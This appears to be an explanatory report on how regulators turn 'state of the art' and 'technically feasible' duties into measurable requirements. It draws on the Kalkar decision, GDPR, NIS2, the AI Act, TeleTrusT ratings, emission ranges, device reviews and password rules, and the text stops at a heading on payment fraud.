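# How regulators turn state-of-the-art requirements into measurable duties, and how to do it for AI robustness and evaluation

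## What "state of the art" and "technically feasible" mean in law

A state-of-the-art requirement is a legal duty to protect people with measures as good as current technology offers, but the law does not list those measures. European laws on data protection, cybersecurity, medical devices, industrial pollution and artificial intelligence all contain such requirements. Some also use the phrase "technically feasible", which limits a duty to what working technology allows. Phrases like these are called dynamic references because their content changes with technology while the text of the law stays the same. Most of the difficulty is in working out what they require of a particular company at a particular time.

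The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data with a secret key, began as research at IBM in the early 1970s. By the end of the decade the US government had made it a federal standard and manufacturers were selling chips that ran it. In the 1980s banks used it routinely, for instance to protect traffic from cash machines. Then computers became fast enough to try every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days, and in 2005 the US standards agency withdrew the standard. If a 1980 law had required DES by name, companies would still have had to use it in 2000, when any well-funded attacker could break it, whereas a duty to encrypt according to the state of the art would have required them to replace it.

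Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023), in a guideline for the German IT security association TeleTrusT, describe the same four stages for security measures in general. A measure begins as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes part of the "generally accepted rules of technology" as its use spreads. It drops out when experts stop trusting it, perhaps because attackers have broken it or the manufacturer has ended support. They consider market entry fairly easy to identify, but think it is much harder to tell when a state-of-the-art measure has become merely a generally accepted one.

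(The phrase also has older legal uses, as Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, points out. Patent examiners compare an invention with the state of the art to judge whether it is new, and a manufacturer can sometimes escape liability by showing that the knowledge of the day could not have revealed a defect. Neither use tells a company what protection to install.)

### The three levels of the Kalkar decision

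The names of these stages go back to a dispute about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a plant only if the applicant took every precaution that existing science and technology made necessary. An appeal court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament had to set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the open wording and distinguished three levels at which a law can refer to technology.

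The generally accepted rules of technology are the lowest level. An agency or court only has to establish what most practitioners think. The usual evidence is published technical standards. According to Schmitz, German lawyers presume that the standards of DIN, the national standards body, reflect the accepted rules, but an opponent can rebut the presumption. Heselhaus (2023) notes in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, that the obvious case for rebuttal is an outdated standard. Lawyers disagree about whether a simple majority of experts is enough or the view has to be overwhelmingly dominant. The Court thought the main drawback of this level was that it lags behind developing technology.

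The state of the art is a more demanding standard. According to the Court, a measure can meet it without being generally recognized or confirmed in practice, which makes the relevant facts harder for agencies and courts to establish. They can no longer rely on what most practitioners accept, and must resolve technical disagreements themselves. Bartels and colleagues define the state of the art as the measure available on the market that most effectively achieves the law's protective aim.

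How much proof of effectiveness is needed is less settled than the definition suggests. Market entry alone seems too weak a test, since a vendor can launch a product that does not work, and Bartels and colleagues themselves list successful testing in practice among their further criteria for products. Germany's emissions statute ties the state of the art to "practical suitability". Heselhaus reads this as at least one successful use, but leaves open whether a pilot plant or use abroad counts. The University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit* describes the result as a relative level of protection, which employers find by comparing the solutions that businesses already run. A measure is therefore state of the art because it works better than the alternatives in use, and it can lose that status to a better one.

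The strictest standard is the state of science and technology. It is judged by the latest research, whether or not anyone sells a product based on it. If the necessary protection does not exist yet, the activity may have to wait until someone develops it. Legislators will usually accept that delay only for something like nuclear power.

Only this highest level was at issue in Kalkar. The Court described the other two in a few sentences for contrast. It took the scheme from the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer, who had published it two years earlier. Heselhaus records one school that sees no sufficient difference between the accepted rules and the state of the art, and another that sees no essential difference between any of the levels. German courts have sometimes confused the terms too. The three-level scheme has nonetheless dominated German law ever since. Schmitz argues that it also works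 for EU law, because it does not depend on the subject of the statute. This is a scholar's proposal, but a sensible one, because EU legislation has no general definition of its own.

### Where cost comes in

Schmitz calls the state of the art a purely objective criterion, as do Bartels and colleagues. The most effective available measure is the same for a village clinic as for a national bank, whatever their budgets. Budgets matter at a separate step, because other words in the same provision require measures to be "appropriate" or "proportionate", or let the company consider "the cost of implementation". Schmitz infers this separation from the structure of the texts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists cost as a further factor next to the state of the art, so cost can hardly be part of the state of the art.

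Heselhaus disagrees, at least for environmental law. He finds that the state of the art includes economic considerations in the EU, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, sometimes explicitly and sometimes tacitly. But the two positions are closer than they look. The Swiss waste ordinance, one of his examples, bases the standard on a medium-sized, financially healthy business in the industry, so a struggling company cannot use its own finances to justify a lower standard. For the GDPR, the objective reading seems clearly better, because including cost in the state of the art would count it twice.

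### The same phrase in different statutes

The table gives short extracts from the main EU provisions. A "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on its behalf. The NIS2 Directive is the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors such as energy and health. A "provider" under the AI Act is the company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

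| Provision | Duty | Words that set the level | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20(2) | Controller sends a person's data directly to another controller | "where technically feasible" | None |
| GDPR, Article 25(1) | Controller builds data protection into its processing | "taking into account the state of the art" | Cost, type of processing, risk |
| GDPR, Article 32(1) | Controller and processor keep personal data secure | "taking into account the state of the art" | Cost, type of processing, risk |
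| Medical Devices Regulation, Annex I, section 1 | Manufacturer makes devices safe and effective | "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Benefit to the patient |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Annex I, section 17.2 | Manufacturer develops device software | "in accordance with the state of the art" | Principles of software development and risk management |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 21(1) | Organisations secure their networks and systems | "taking into account the state-of-the-art" | Relevant standards, cost, risk |
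| AI Act, Article 8(1) | High-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements | "the generally acknowledged state of the art", to take into account | Intended purpose |
| AI Act, Article 15(1) | High-risk AI systems perform well and consistently | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | None in this paragraph |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider marks AI-generated content so that machines can detect it | "as far as this is technically feasible" | Type of content, cost, generally acknowledged state of the art |
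| AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Provider evaluates a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | None in this point |

How strict a state-of-the-art duty is depends mostly on its verb. A manufacturer that must act in accordance with the state of the art is in breach if it falls short of it. A company that must take the state of the art into account has to find out what the best available measure is and weigh it against the other listed factors. It may then choose a weaker measure if it has good reasons, but it cannot plead ignorance of the better one. Under the GDPR, it also has to document how it considered the state of the art, as Bartels and colleagues stress.

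Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 imposed both kinds of duty. Operators of critical infrastructure had to keep their security at a level corresponding to the state of the art, while providers of online services had to take it into account, within their technical and economic means. Even operators did not have to take measures whose expense was out of proportion to the consequences of a failure.

The EU AI Act contains a small mismatch of this kind. In Recital 74, high-risk systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices) should meet an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "in accordance with" the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 8 uses the softer phrase "taking into account". A recital helps readers interpret the binding articles but creates no duty, so the wording of Article 8 probably prevails. Article 15, which covers robustness,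 does not mention the state of the art in its basic duty. The state of the art is still relevant there because Article 8 governs all the requirements for high-risk systems.

The qualifier "generally acknowledged" fits oddly with the Kalkar scale, where the state of the art does not require general recognition. The natural reading is that a measure must be among the most effective available and that experts must also accept it, which sets the bar somewhere below the plain state of the art. Article 55 has no such qualifier. Its duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and the EU's code of practice for those models places the state of the art above best practice. In Article 55, "state of the art" describes the evaluation tools, not the model, so a provider that tests a model with such tools and finds it dangerous has still performed the evaluation.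 Other duties govern what the provider must then do about the danger.

Heselhaus found the same variety inside a single statute. In the German text of the Medical Devices Regulation, device software must follow the "state of the art", patient safety depends on the "generally acknowledged" version, and the plan for a clinical trial must reflect the "state of science and technology". He concludes that the phrase has a fixed meaning only within a single provision, and he suggests that the standard is stricter the more directly a provision concerns patients' health. The first conclusion is convincing. The second is less so, because it requires him to treat the health risk from device software as modest, which is hard to accept for the software that runs an infusion pump. He also admits some surprise that patient safety gets the "generally acknowledged" wording, which he explains by the accompanying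 duty to reduce risks as far as possible.

"State of the art" describes a level of protection to reach or consider, while "technically feasible" limits a duty. For example, GDPR Article 20(2) requires a company to send a customer's data directly to another company only where this is technically feasible. If the two companies' systems cannot exchange data, the duty does not apply, though the customer can still ask for a copy and transfer it themselves. What counts as either changes with technology, so a company that could truthfully call a transfer impossible one year may have to make it the next.

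### Best available techniques

The closest relative of the state of the art with a full statutory definition comes from pollution law. Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, large plants have to use the "best available techniques", which the directive defines as "the most effective and advanced stage in the development of activities" and of the methods for operating them. That stage has to show that particular techniques are practically suitable as a basis for emission limits and other permit conditions. The definition then takes the three words separately:

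- "Techniques" covers the technology and also how operators design, build, maintain, run and close the plant.
- "Available" means that the technique has reached a scale at which the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering costs and advantages. It may come from another country, provided that the operator can reasonably get access to it.
- "Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole.

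Cost is therefore part of the definition here, under the word "available", whereas the GDPR keeps it separate. On the reading Heselhaus favours, authorities first identify the best techniques by their environmental benefit and only then ask which are economically bearable. Otherwise, a high price could exclude a technique before anyone had looked at what it achieves. EU officials told him in interviews that, in practice, the experts who identify these techniques seldom discuss economic viability openly and generally treat a technique as available once it is on sale.

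This regime is interesting for other fields because it gives permit authorities numbers to work with. The European Commission runs an exchange of information between member states, industry and environmental groups, known as the Seville process, and adopts the results as formal decisions. These contain the emission levels that plants using the best techniques can achieve. Authorities may set stricter limits but cannot require a particular technique, so operators can choose how to meet the limits. The process is slow. According to Heselhaus, ten to eleven years pass between updates, and plants then have four years to adapt.

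### Why legislators leave the terms open

The usual reason for open wording is that technology develops faster than legislation. The German cybersecurity agency BSI gives this reason in *Implementing the “state of the art”* and adds that the necessary measures differ too much from case to case for any general description to be complete. The judges in Kalkar went further and treated open wording as a form of protection. They thought rigid rules would hold back technical progress and leave people less safe, so some legal uncertainty was worth tolerating. Heselhaus adds that when a statute names a technique, manufacturers tend to drop other lines of development that the law does not reward. Open wording also means that an operator with a permit cannot insist on the standard that applied when the authority granted it.

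Legal theorists discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. ("Standard" here means an open-ended legal command such as "drive carefully", not a technical standard such as DIN's.) Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because every company has to predict what the authority will decide and every adjudicator has to work out the answer. A rule is therefore worth the extra work when the same question comes up often, since lawmakers answer it once and everyone else relies on that answer.

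In technology law, the argument gives reasons both for and against detailed rules. Thousands of companies have to decide how to encrypt customer data, and it is wasteful for each to research the answer alone. But the answer goes out of date, and a rule that needs rewriting every year loses much of its cost advantage. Kaplow also separates the timing of a command from its level of detail, which is perhaps more useful to regulators. Even when a statute uses an open phrase, regulators or others can still give it detailed content in advance, by a quicker route than legislation.

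Until somebody defines the standard, companies cannot be sure beforehand what the law requires of them, and an authority that objects to a company's measures has to show that they fall short. Heselhaus points out that judges and officials must first formulate the general standard and only then apply it to the facts, which leaves agencies and courts with work that legislators avoided. He expects this to produce uneven enforcement, with small and poorly staffed authorities, such as those in the smaller Swiss cantons, least able to keep up. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is indirect. He cites the amount of effort behind the Seville process and the trouble that national administrations have had in adopting its results on time, and he has no count of missed violations.

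Some of the scholars whom Heselhaus surveys also object on democratic grounds that the legislature uses technology clauses to avoid value judgments and leave them to engineers. The Court's answer in Kalkar was that parliament had made the fundamental decision, to permit nuclear power subject to the best possible protection, and could leave the assessment of particular risks to an executive better equipped to keep adjusting it. That arrangement works well for technical questions, but less well for deciding how to weigh safety against cost.

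### Who fills the gap

Legislators can specify part of what terms like "state of the art" require through secondary rules, which governments can change faster than statutes. France lets ministers set security rules for essential services by order. Germany has detailed administrative instructions on air pollution. According to Heselhaus, courts treat these instructions as binding only until advances in science and technology overtake them.

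Regulators and agencies issue guidance. The *Publications* page of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists technical guidance on how digital infrastructure companies and similar businesses can implement NIS2. In Germany, industry associations could propose security standards for their own sector and submit them to the BSI for approval. The water industry was the first to succeed, in August 2017. Bartels and colleagues complain that outsiders could not tell which criteria the industry had used to choose the measures or the BSI had used to approve them. Schmitz worries that associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

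Standards bodies write the technical documents that most companies rely on in their daily work. Under EU product law, a product that follows some of these documents, the harmonised standards, is presumed to comply with the law. For AI, Recital 74 encourages the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to promote benchmarks and measurement methods.

Courts decide last, and they can go beyond the written rules. In 2015 Germany's Federal Administrative Court decided a case about an exhaust-air cleaning system for a chicken-fattening plant near a residential area. The administrative instructions on air pollution did not require such a system, but the court held that the precautionary principle allowed authorities to demand protection beyond the state of the art, because airborne biological particles posed a sufficient risk to health. The court rejected the objection that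 the plant could no longer operate profitably, because the owner could move it and competitors building comparable new plants in Germany would have to take the same precautions.

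## Finding out which measures are state of the art on a given date

A company with a state-of-the-art duty has to know which measures qualify on the day it chooses them, and a regulator investigating a break-in two years later has to know which ones qualified back then. In several fields, someone does much of this assessment in advance, so companies and regulators don't have to hire experts to work it out from scratch. In German IT security, an industry association publishes ratings of measures, and operators of critical services can write a standard for their own sector and ask the BSI to approve it. The European Commission sets emission ranges for industrial plants. Medical-device makers, however, have to review the state of the art themselves for each device.

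### The TeleTrusT guideline

TeleTrusT formed a task force on the question in 2015, when the IT Security Act took effect, and published its first guideline in 2016. The task force has more than 40 people in Germany and Austria and has published the guideline in cooperation with ENISA since 2019, according to *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a set of slides from the member firm UNINET. The newest edition came out in German in June 2025. English and Dutch versions followed by October, according to Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025).

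The task force rates types of measure, such as disk encryption or multi-factor authentication (logging in with a second proof of identity besides a password). It does not rate individual products. Bartels and colleagues and UNINET describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Someone proposes a measure in a short summary, and the task force decides whether to take it up.
2. The contributor describes the measure in a standard template, which covers the threats it counters, how it works and what it protects. The template also contains the rating questions.
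3. IT security experts evaluate the contribution anonymously on an online platform.
4. A panel discusses the results and agrees on a rating. It also checks that the text is correct and current. If the panel rejects a contribution, it gives the author reasons, and the author can revise and resubmit.
5. TeleTrusT publishes the measure with its rating, and the task force rates it again later.

The questions cover how far experts recognise the measure and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level from the Kalkar decision, and each answer needs a written justification. The task force converts the answers into points and averages them for each dimension. It then plots the measure on a chart, with proof in practice on the horizontal axis and expert recognition on the vertical axis.

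A line towards the left of the chart marks market entry and separates research from the state of the art. Towards the upper right, the state of the art merges into the generally accepted rules. Measures that experts no longer trust are at the bottom. A measure with full marks on both scales is so well established that something better may already be on sale, so the aim is not the highest score.

This example of the averaging uses invented questions, points and boundaries. An answer earns one point if it is typical of research, two if it is typical of the state of the art, and three if it is typical of the generally accepted rules. The panel rates a login key and a traffic filter, and both average 2.67 on expert recognition.

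| Invented question on proof in practice | Login key | Traffic filter |
|---|---|---|
| How long has it been on sale? | 3 | 3 |
| How widely do companies use it? | 2 | 3 |
| How well documented is its success against attacks? | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.33 |

If the generally accepted rules begin where both averages pass 2.5, the login key and the filter are both state of the art. But one debatable answer can change this result: if the panel decides that companies already use the key very widely, its average rises to 2.67 and it drops to the lower legal level. The filter is more worrying, because it gets the same rating as the key although nobody has shown that it stops attacks. A reader would notice this only from the written justifications, so they are at least as important as the chart.

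In their rating, Bartels and colleagues also deliberately assume that each measure suits its purpose, without checking individual cases. They leave out cost because only the individual company can compare it with its own need for protection. They recommend that companies adapt the method to their own situation, regularly use it to compare their measures with alternatives, and keep the results as evidence.

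The method has changed little over the years, but the catalogue has grown. Alsbih, Bartels and colleagues (2018) covered 20 technical measures, and the 2023 edition covered 30. The additions included network segmentation and endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches computers for suspicious behaviour and helps defenders react. According to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's summary, the 2025 edition adds:

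- "zero trust" architecture, in which a system keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting anything inside the network;
- protection against attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model or slipping it malicious instructions;
- combined security platforms for cloud software;
- more organisational measures, including business continuity, crisis planning and control of suppliers.

Clyde & Co also list confidential computing (which protects data while a computer is processing it) and web application firewalls, but the 2023 edition already had chapters on confidential computing and web application protection.

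CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, a newsletter from another TeleTrusT member, confirms that the 2025 edition still classifies measures by expert recognition and proof in practice. Jannis Stemmann, who wrote it, calls this classification unique and the catalogue very complete, but wonders when it would settle a decision. Even when a company knows that a measure is state of the art, it still has to weigh the cost against the risk. This fairly describes the guideline's limits, though knowing the best measure is still the first step under the GDPR.

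The guideline has no legal force, but Clyde & Co reports that auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, and expects courts to do the same when they judge security under the GDPR. TeleTrusT's *"State of the art" in IT security* calls the guideline a starting point that cannot replace an assessment of the individual case.

### Sector standards approved by the BSI

The BSI describes the sector standards as an opportunity for an industry to use its expertise to define its own state of the art. In a draft guide, which Bartels and colleagues summarise, the agency asked those writing a standard to define its scope and what it should protect, assess the threats to the sector, analyse the resulting risks and derive suitable measures from that analysis. The guide also listed compulsory topics, such as suppliers and equipment management, and specified how detailed the proposals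 had to be.

The measures could come from best practice in the sector, but the authors were supposed to point out where it was not enough and recommend additions.

The water industry's standard consists of an information sheet and a security manual, which the industry updates every year. It is based on the BSI's general catalogue of security measures and adds requirements specific to waterworks and sewage plants. This division of labour is sensible because the agency knows how to secure an office network and the operators know what happens when a pump controller fails.

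German telecoms law leaves less to industry. The Federal Network Agency writes a binding catalogue of security requirements in consultation with the BSI and the federal data protection commissioner. According to the internet industry association eco (2026), the agency had presented a revised draft by January 2026, partly to bring the requirements into line with advances in the state of the art.

### Emission ranges from plant data

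The Seville process for best available techniques produces numbers measured at working plants, which neither German procedure does. For each industry, a bureau of the Commission's research service convenes a technical working group with experts from member states, industry and environmental organisations. The group first decides which processes and pollutants to examine.

The bureau then sends questionnaires to individual plants. Operators report their emissions and the details needed to compare them, such as the fuel, the installed equipment, the measurement method and the averaging period. The bureau uses these data to draft a reference document that describes the techniques and proposes emission ranges. The working group comments on the draft and tries to reach consensus at a final meeting. If a member still disagrees and has technical or economic data to support the objection, the bureau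 records the dissent in the document. A forum representing the same interests then gives an opinion, member states vote, and the Commission adopts the main conclusions as a binding decision.

The conclusions for large combustion plants, for example, give a range for nitrogen oxides of 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas, as a yearly average, for existing plants that burn pulverised coal and have a thermal input of at least 300 megawatts. For new plants the range is 65 to 85. Both ranges start at 65 because the best existing plants perform as well as new ones, but the upper end is higher for existing plants because old boilers are difficult to retrofit.

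An operator can compare its own readings directly with such a range. The bureau still depends on operators for its data, and a working group can argue for a long time over where to set the upper end. But the argument is about published figures, so outsiders can follow it.

### The device maker's own review

Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the manufacturer must establish and document the state of the art in the device's clinical evaluation. The definition is less demanding than TeleTrusT's. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and 2020 guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group both describe a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note to the definition, the state of the art is currently accepted good practice in technology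 and medicine, and "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution".

This "generally acknowledged" state of the art is close to the generally accepted rules of technology. The AI Act uses the same phrase for high-risk AI systems, so their providers may well cite the medical definition to support a less demanding reading.

The review resembles a systematic review in medical research. The manufacturer writes down in advance which databases and search terms it will use and which studies it will include. It assesses the quality of what it finds and summarises the current treatments for the condition, including drugs, surgery and competing devices, along with their benefits and risks. From this it derives the measures of safety and performance that its device has to match, and compares its own clinical data with them. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a certifier known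 as a notified body normally checks the result.

The replacement rate for hip implants is one possible benchmark of this kind. In 2000 Britain's health-technology institute, NICE, recommended implants for which no more than 10% of patients needed a replacement within ten years. In 2014 it lowered the figure to 5%. The same implant, with a 7% replacement rate, would have met the 2000 benchmark and failed the 2014 one. NICE set these figures for the British health service, not for EU device law, but a manufacturer could reasonably use them in its review.

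ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to keep collecting information about the generally acknowledged state of the art after a device's launch, and to consider whether that information changes their judgment of the device's risks.

| Procedure | Who decides | Main evidence | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleTrusT guideline | Panel of the association's task force | Expert answers on recognition and proof in practice | New edition planned every two years, smaller revisions between | Rating for a type of measure |
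| German sector standard | Industry proposes, BSI approves | Risk analysis for the sector | Yearly in the water industry | Set of measures for one sector |
| Best available techniques | Commission, after a vote by member states | Emissions measured at plants | About every ten years | Numerical ranges |
| Medical-device review | Manufacturer, usually checked by a notified body | Clinical studies of the device and its alternatives | Continuous, with yearly follow-up reports for implants and the highest-risk devices | Benchmarks for one device |

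### Vendors as judges

TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"* lists 40 contributors, many of whom work for companies that sell security products or services. Only one has a university affiliation, three work for the TÜV testing companies, and none is listed as working for a regulator. Vendors may therefore rate what they sell as state of the art.

This could have happened with endpoint detection. The 2018 edition had no chapter on it and no contributor from CrowdStrike, one of the best-known vendors. The 2023 edition had a chapter and two CrowdStrike contributors. The change does not show that they wrote the chapter or influenced the rating, and there were good independent reasons to include the technology, such as the US president's 2021 order that federal civilian agencies deploy it. But the published record is not enough to rule out bias.

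TeleTrusT's procedure has several safeguards. Experts rate measures anonymously, a panel has to agree, the contributors' names are public, and the association invites public comment on each revision. The task force rates types of measure, so no vendor can have its own product declared state of the art. Vendors also know more than most people about which defences work.

These safeguards help stop one vendor from favouring itself over competitors, but they do much less to stop all vendors from favouring a large catalogue. Every seller of cloud security tools gains if companies believe that the law expects such tools. In CyberCompare's newsletter, Stemmann recommends the guideline as a way to justify security budgets and notes that parts of it go far beyond what insurers usually ask for. Some of the advice on choosing a manufacturer also favours established firms. Bartels and colleagues want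 buyers to check that the manufacturer has the finances to support the product through further life cycles. This is prudent, but it has little to do with how well the product works today.

Industry also takes part in the other procedures. Polluting companies supply the Seville bureau's data, and a device maker writes its own review and pays the notified body that checks it. But in those procedures, someone with other interests, such as an environmental group or a certifier, sees the evidence before the decision. A TeleTrusT panel with voting members from the BSI, universities and customers would be an inexpensive improvement.

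A government can instead determine for itself which measures are state of the art. In a statement to the German parliament, the BSI recommended analysing the state of the art continuously and independently of manufacturers. A 2021 reform then tasked the agency with developing a state of the art for the security of IT products. The industry association eco questioned the agency's power to define the standard, and the Bundesrat (2021), which represents the German states, asked whether the law should require close cooperation with others.

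### Unpublished criteria

The TeleTrusT guidelines of 2018 and 2023 both contain the complaint that the criteria behind the water industry's standard are unclear. The 2023 guideline may simply repeat the earlier passage, so this is weak evidence that nothing changed in between. The BSI could also reply that its guide set out for everyone which steps and topics a standard had to cover.

That reply is only partly convincing, because readers cannot tell from a list of topics why one measure was good enough and another was not. Some of the analysis can reasonably stay secret, since a detailed account of weaknesses in waterworks would help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the general criteria for approval. TeleTrusT does better because it publishes the completed rating for each measure in its guideline, although the guideline includes only the measures that passed.

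Public criteria can also be too coarse. The 2025 edition rates "zero trust" as a category, which doesn't establish whether a particular design is acceptable. In August 2026, members of the association were asking the BSI what it would accept under NIS2. TeleTrusT (2026) describes a system that checks a user before granting access but then leaves a direct and largely permanent connection open. The members wanted to know how the BSI rates this design and whether especially sensitive systems need further isolation.

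### Market entry and proof of effectiveness

Bartels and colleagues describe research-stage measures as untested in practice, yet in their account a launch is enough to make them state of the art. The explanatory memorandum to the IT Security Act, which the BSI quotes, seems to require more, since a measure's practical suitability has to appear assured. It refers to technical standards and to comparable methods that have already succeeded in practice.

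The best argument for the TeleTrusT approach is that requiring long experience with a measure would erase the difference between the state of the art and the generally accepted rules. The delay would also benefit attackers. On balance, market entry should be necessary but not sufficient. A measure should also have passed some credible test, which the guideline already calls for with individual products. A measure can pass such a test before it has been in use for years.

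TeleTrusT's own people may apply a stricter test than their definition suggests. UNINET's slides from April 2025 use post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, as an example of a measure that is "not yet" state of the art. By then, Signal and Apple had been using it in their messaging services for a year or more. UNINET labels the example as constructed, so it is not a verdict of the panel, but a strict market-entry rule would have counted post-quantum cryptography as state of the art.

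Better evidence is harder to get in security than in pollution control. A sensor in a chimney can measure nitrogen oxides directly, but a year without a break-in is weak evidence that a security measure works, because it may only mean that no competent attacker tried. Simulated attacks can provide some of the missing evidence. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs them against endpoint detection products and publishes the results. But participation is voluntary, and CyberCompare notes that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in the 2025 round.

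## Choosing what the duty should measure

A regulator who knows which measures are state of the art still has to decide what to write into the duty. It can require a particular measure (a named control). It can set a technical threshold, such as how hard a password must be to guess, or an outcome threshold, such as how much fraud a bank may have. It can also impose a process duty, such as testing security every year, and leave most of the choice of measures to the company. An inspector must check something different in each case, and a company can comply with any of these duties and still be insecure.

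### A named control: no universal default passwords

Manufacturers used to ship cameras and routers with the same login on every unit, often "admin" for both username and password. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about sixty such logins, and attackers used the devices to knock major websites offline.

The UK took five and a half years to make a ban on default passwords law, even though the rule was simple and industry already knew it. The government published a voluntary code of practice in October 2018, and its first guideline was to stop using default passwords. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* gave ministers the power to make such requirements binding.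 They signed the regulations in September 2023, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, and the ban took effect on 29 April 2024.

The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires each password to be unique to the product or chosen by the user. Unique passwords must not follow a counter, as "password1" and "password2" do, or come from public information. Manufacturers can derive them from serial numbers only by using encryption or keyed hashing accepted under "good industry practice". These rules do not cover the factory default state, so a router may still start up with "admin" if setup requires the owner to replace it.

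An inspector can buy a few units of the same model, set them up and compare the passwords. This is cheap, and if two passwords match, there is little to argue about. But the regulations also ban passwords that are "otherwise guessable" in a way that good industry practice would not accept, and they define that practice by what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would do. If a manufacturer gave each camera a different random four-digit password, the inspector would have to rely on this open-ended clause and argue about what such a cryptographer would accept.

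The ban stops one kind of attack. An owner can still choose "123456", and an attacker may get in through a software flaw without a password. The details can also go out of date. The regulations let a manufacturer comply by meeting the relevant provisions of the 2020 edition of EN 303 645, but ETSI published a newer edition in 2024. Ministers have since accepted security labels from Japan and Singapore as alternatives, and they must publish a first review of the regulations by April 2029.

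Banning a reliably bad practice is usually safer than requiring one that is currently good. Slow revision of a ban on universal default passwords probably does little harm, because it is hard to imagine a technology that would make them safe again. Slow revision would have done much more harm if the law had required DES encryption by name, because DES is no longer secure.

### A technical threshold: bits of guessing difficulty

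The French data protection authority also regulates passwords, but with a number. CNIL's *Security of Personal Data* (2024) sets minimum levels of "entropy", which here means the number of possible passwords, written as a power of two. A password with 80 bits of entropy is one of 2⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities. If someone draws a password of L characters at random from a set of N symbols, the formula is:

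entropy = L × log₂(N)

CNIL asks for 80 bits by default. It accepts 50 if the service also restricts access, for example by blocking an account after ten failed attempts. For equipment the user owns, such as a SIM card, it accepts 13 bits if the device locks after three failures. Four random digits give 10,000 possibilities, or about 13 bits, so a thief with three guesses has a 0.03% chance of success.

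The same four digits would be useless against someone who had stolen a company's password database and could make billions of guesses on their own computers. Any threshold for resisting attack, including one for an AI model, has to specify what the attacker can do.

Pialat (2026), in *One password to rule them all*, an article from CNIL's own research lab, compares two passwords, "Motdepasse123!" (French for "Password123!") and "xB#3Tt!bYak$c2". Both have 14 characters and mix capitals, small letters, digits and symbols. A standard American keyboard can produce 95 characters, so the formula gives the same result for each:

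14 × log₂(95) ≈ 14 × 6.57 ≈ 92 bits

Both easily pass the 80-bit threshold. A CNIL app that teaches teenagers about online safety estimates that cracking "Motdepasse123!" would take 19 trillion years. If the user ticks a box to indicate that the password contains guessable words, the estimate drops to "instant".

The formula is correct only if the user picks the characters at random, and people rarely do. Attackers know this and try familiar words with common endings first. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 words, tries each with and without a capital letter, and adds 1,000 popular endings such as "123!". That makes 200 million combinations, or about 28 bits. Against this attacker, "Motdepasse123!" loses 64 of its 92 bits, while the random password loses none.

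PINs have the same problem. Pialat shows that people often choose birth dates. A thief who correctly guesses that a phone's PIN is a day and month has only 366 possibilities to try, so three attempts have a 0.8% chance of success, about 27 times the official figure.

An inspector can test the threshold by entering weak passwords on the website and counting the failures before it locks the account. The inspector cannot easily check how users chose their passwords, because a properly run service stores them only in scrambled form. Stricter composition rules may not help either. The Government of Canada (2025) warns in password guidelines for its own departments that complexity rules backfire because users do the bare minimum to pass.

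A service could compare new passwords with lists of leaked ones, although Pialat notes that using stolen data raises legal questions. It could also generate the password itself, which would make the formula's assumption true.

CNIL's examples also fall slightly short of the numbers they illustrate. Its guide says that 12 characters of all four types are enough for 80 bits, but with 95 available characters they give just under 79. Its example for 50 bits, eight characters of three types, gives only 48 if the types are capitals, small letters and digits. The differences hardly matter for security, but in an enforcement case a company would want to know whether it had to meet the number or the example.

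In *Passwords* (2021), a consultation notice, CNIL described its password recommendation as soft law and said it was updating it for the new state of the art. Such a recommendation does not bind companies directly, but it can help CNIL decide whether they have met their GDPR duties. Password security was one of the issues in CNIL's 2022 decision against the chat service Discord (analysed in Lecroart, 2023, *Analyse de la délibération de la CNIL no SAN-2022-020*). Regulators have to raise minimum password strength, like minimum key lengths for encryption, as computers get faster.

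### An outcome threshold: payment fraud

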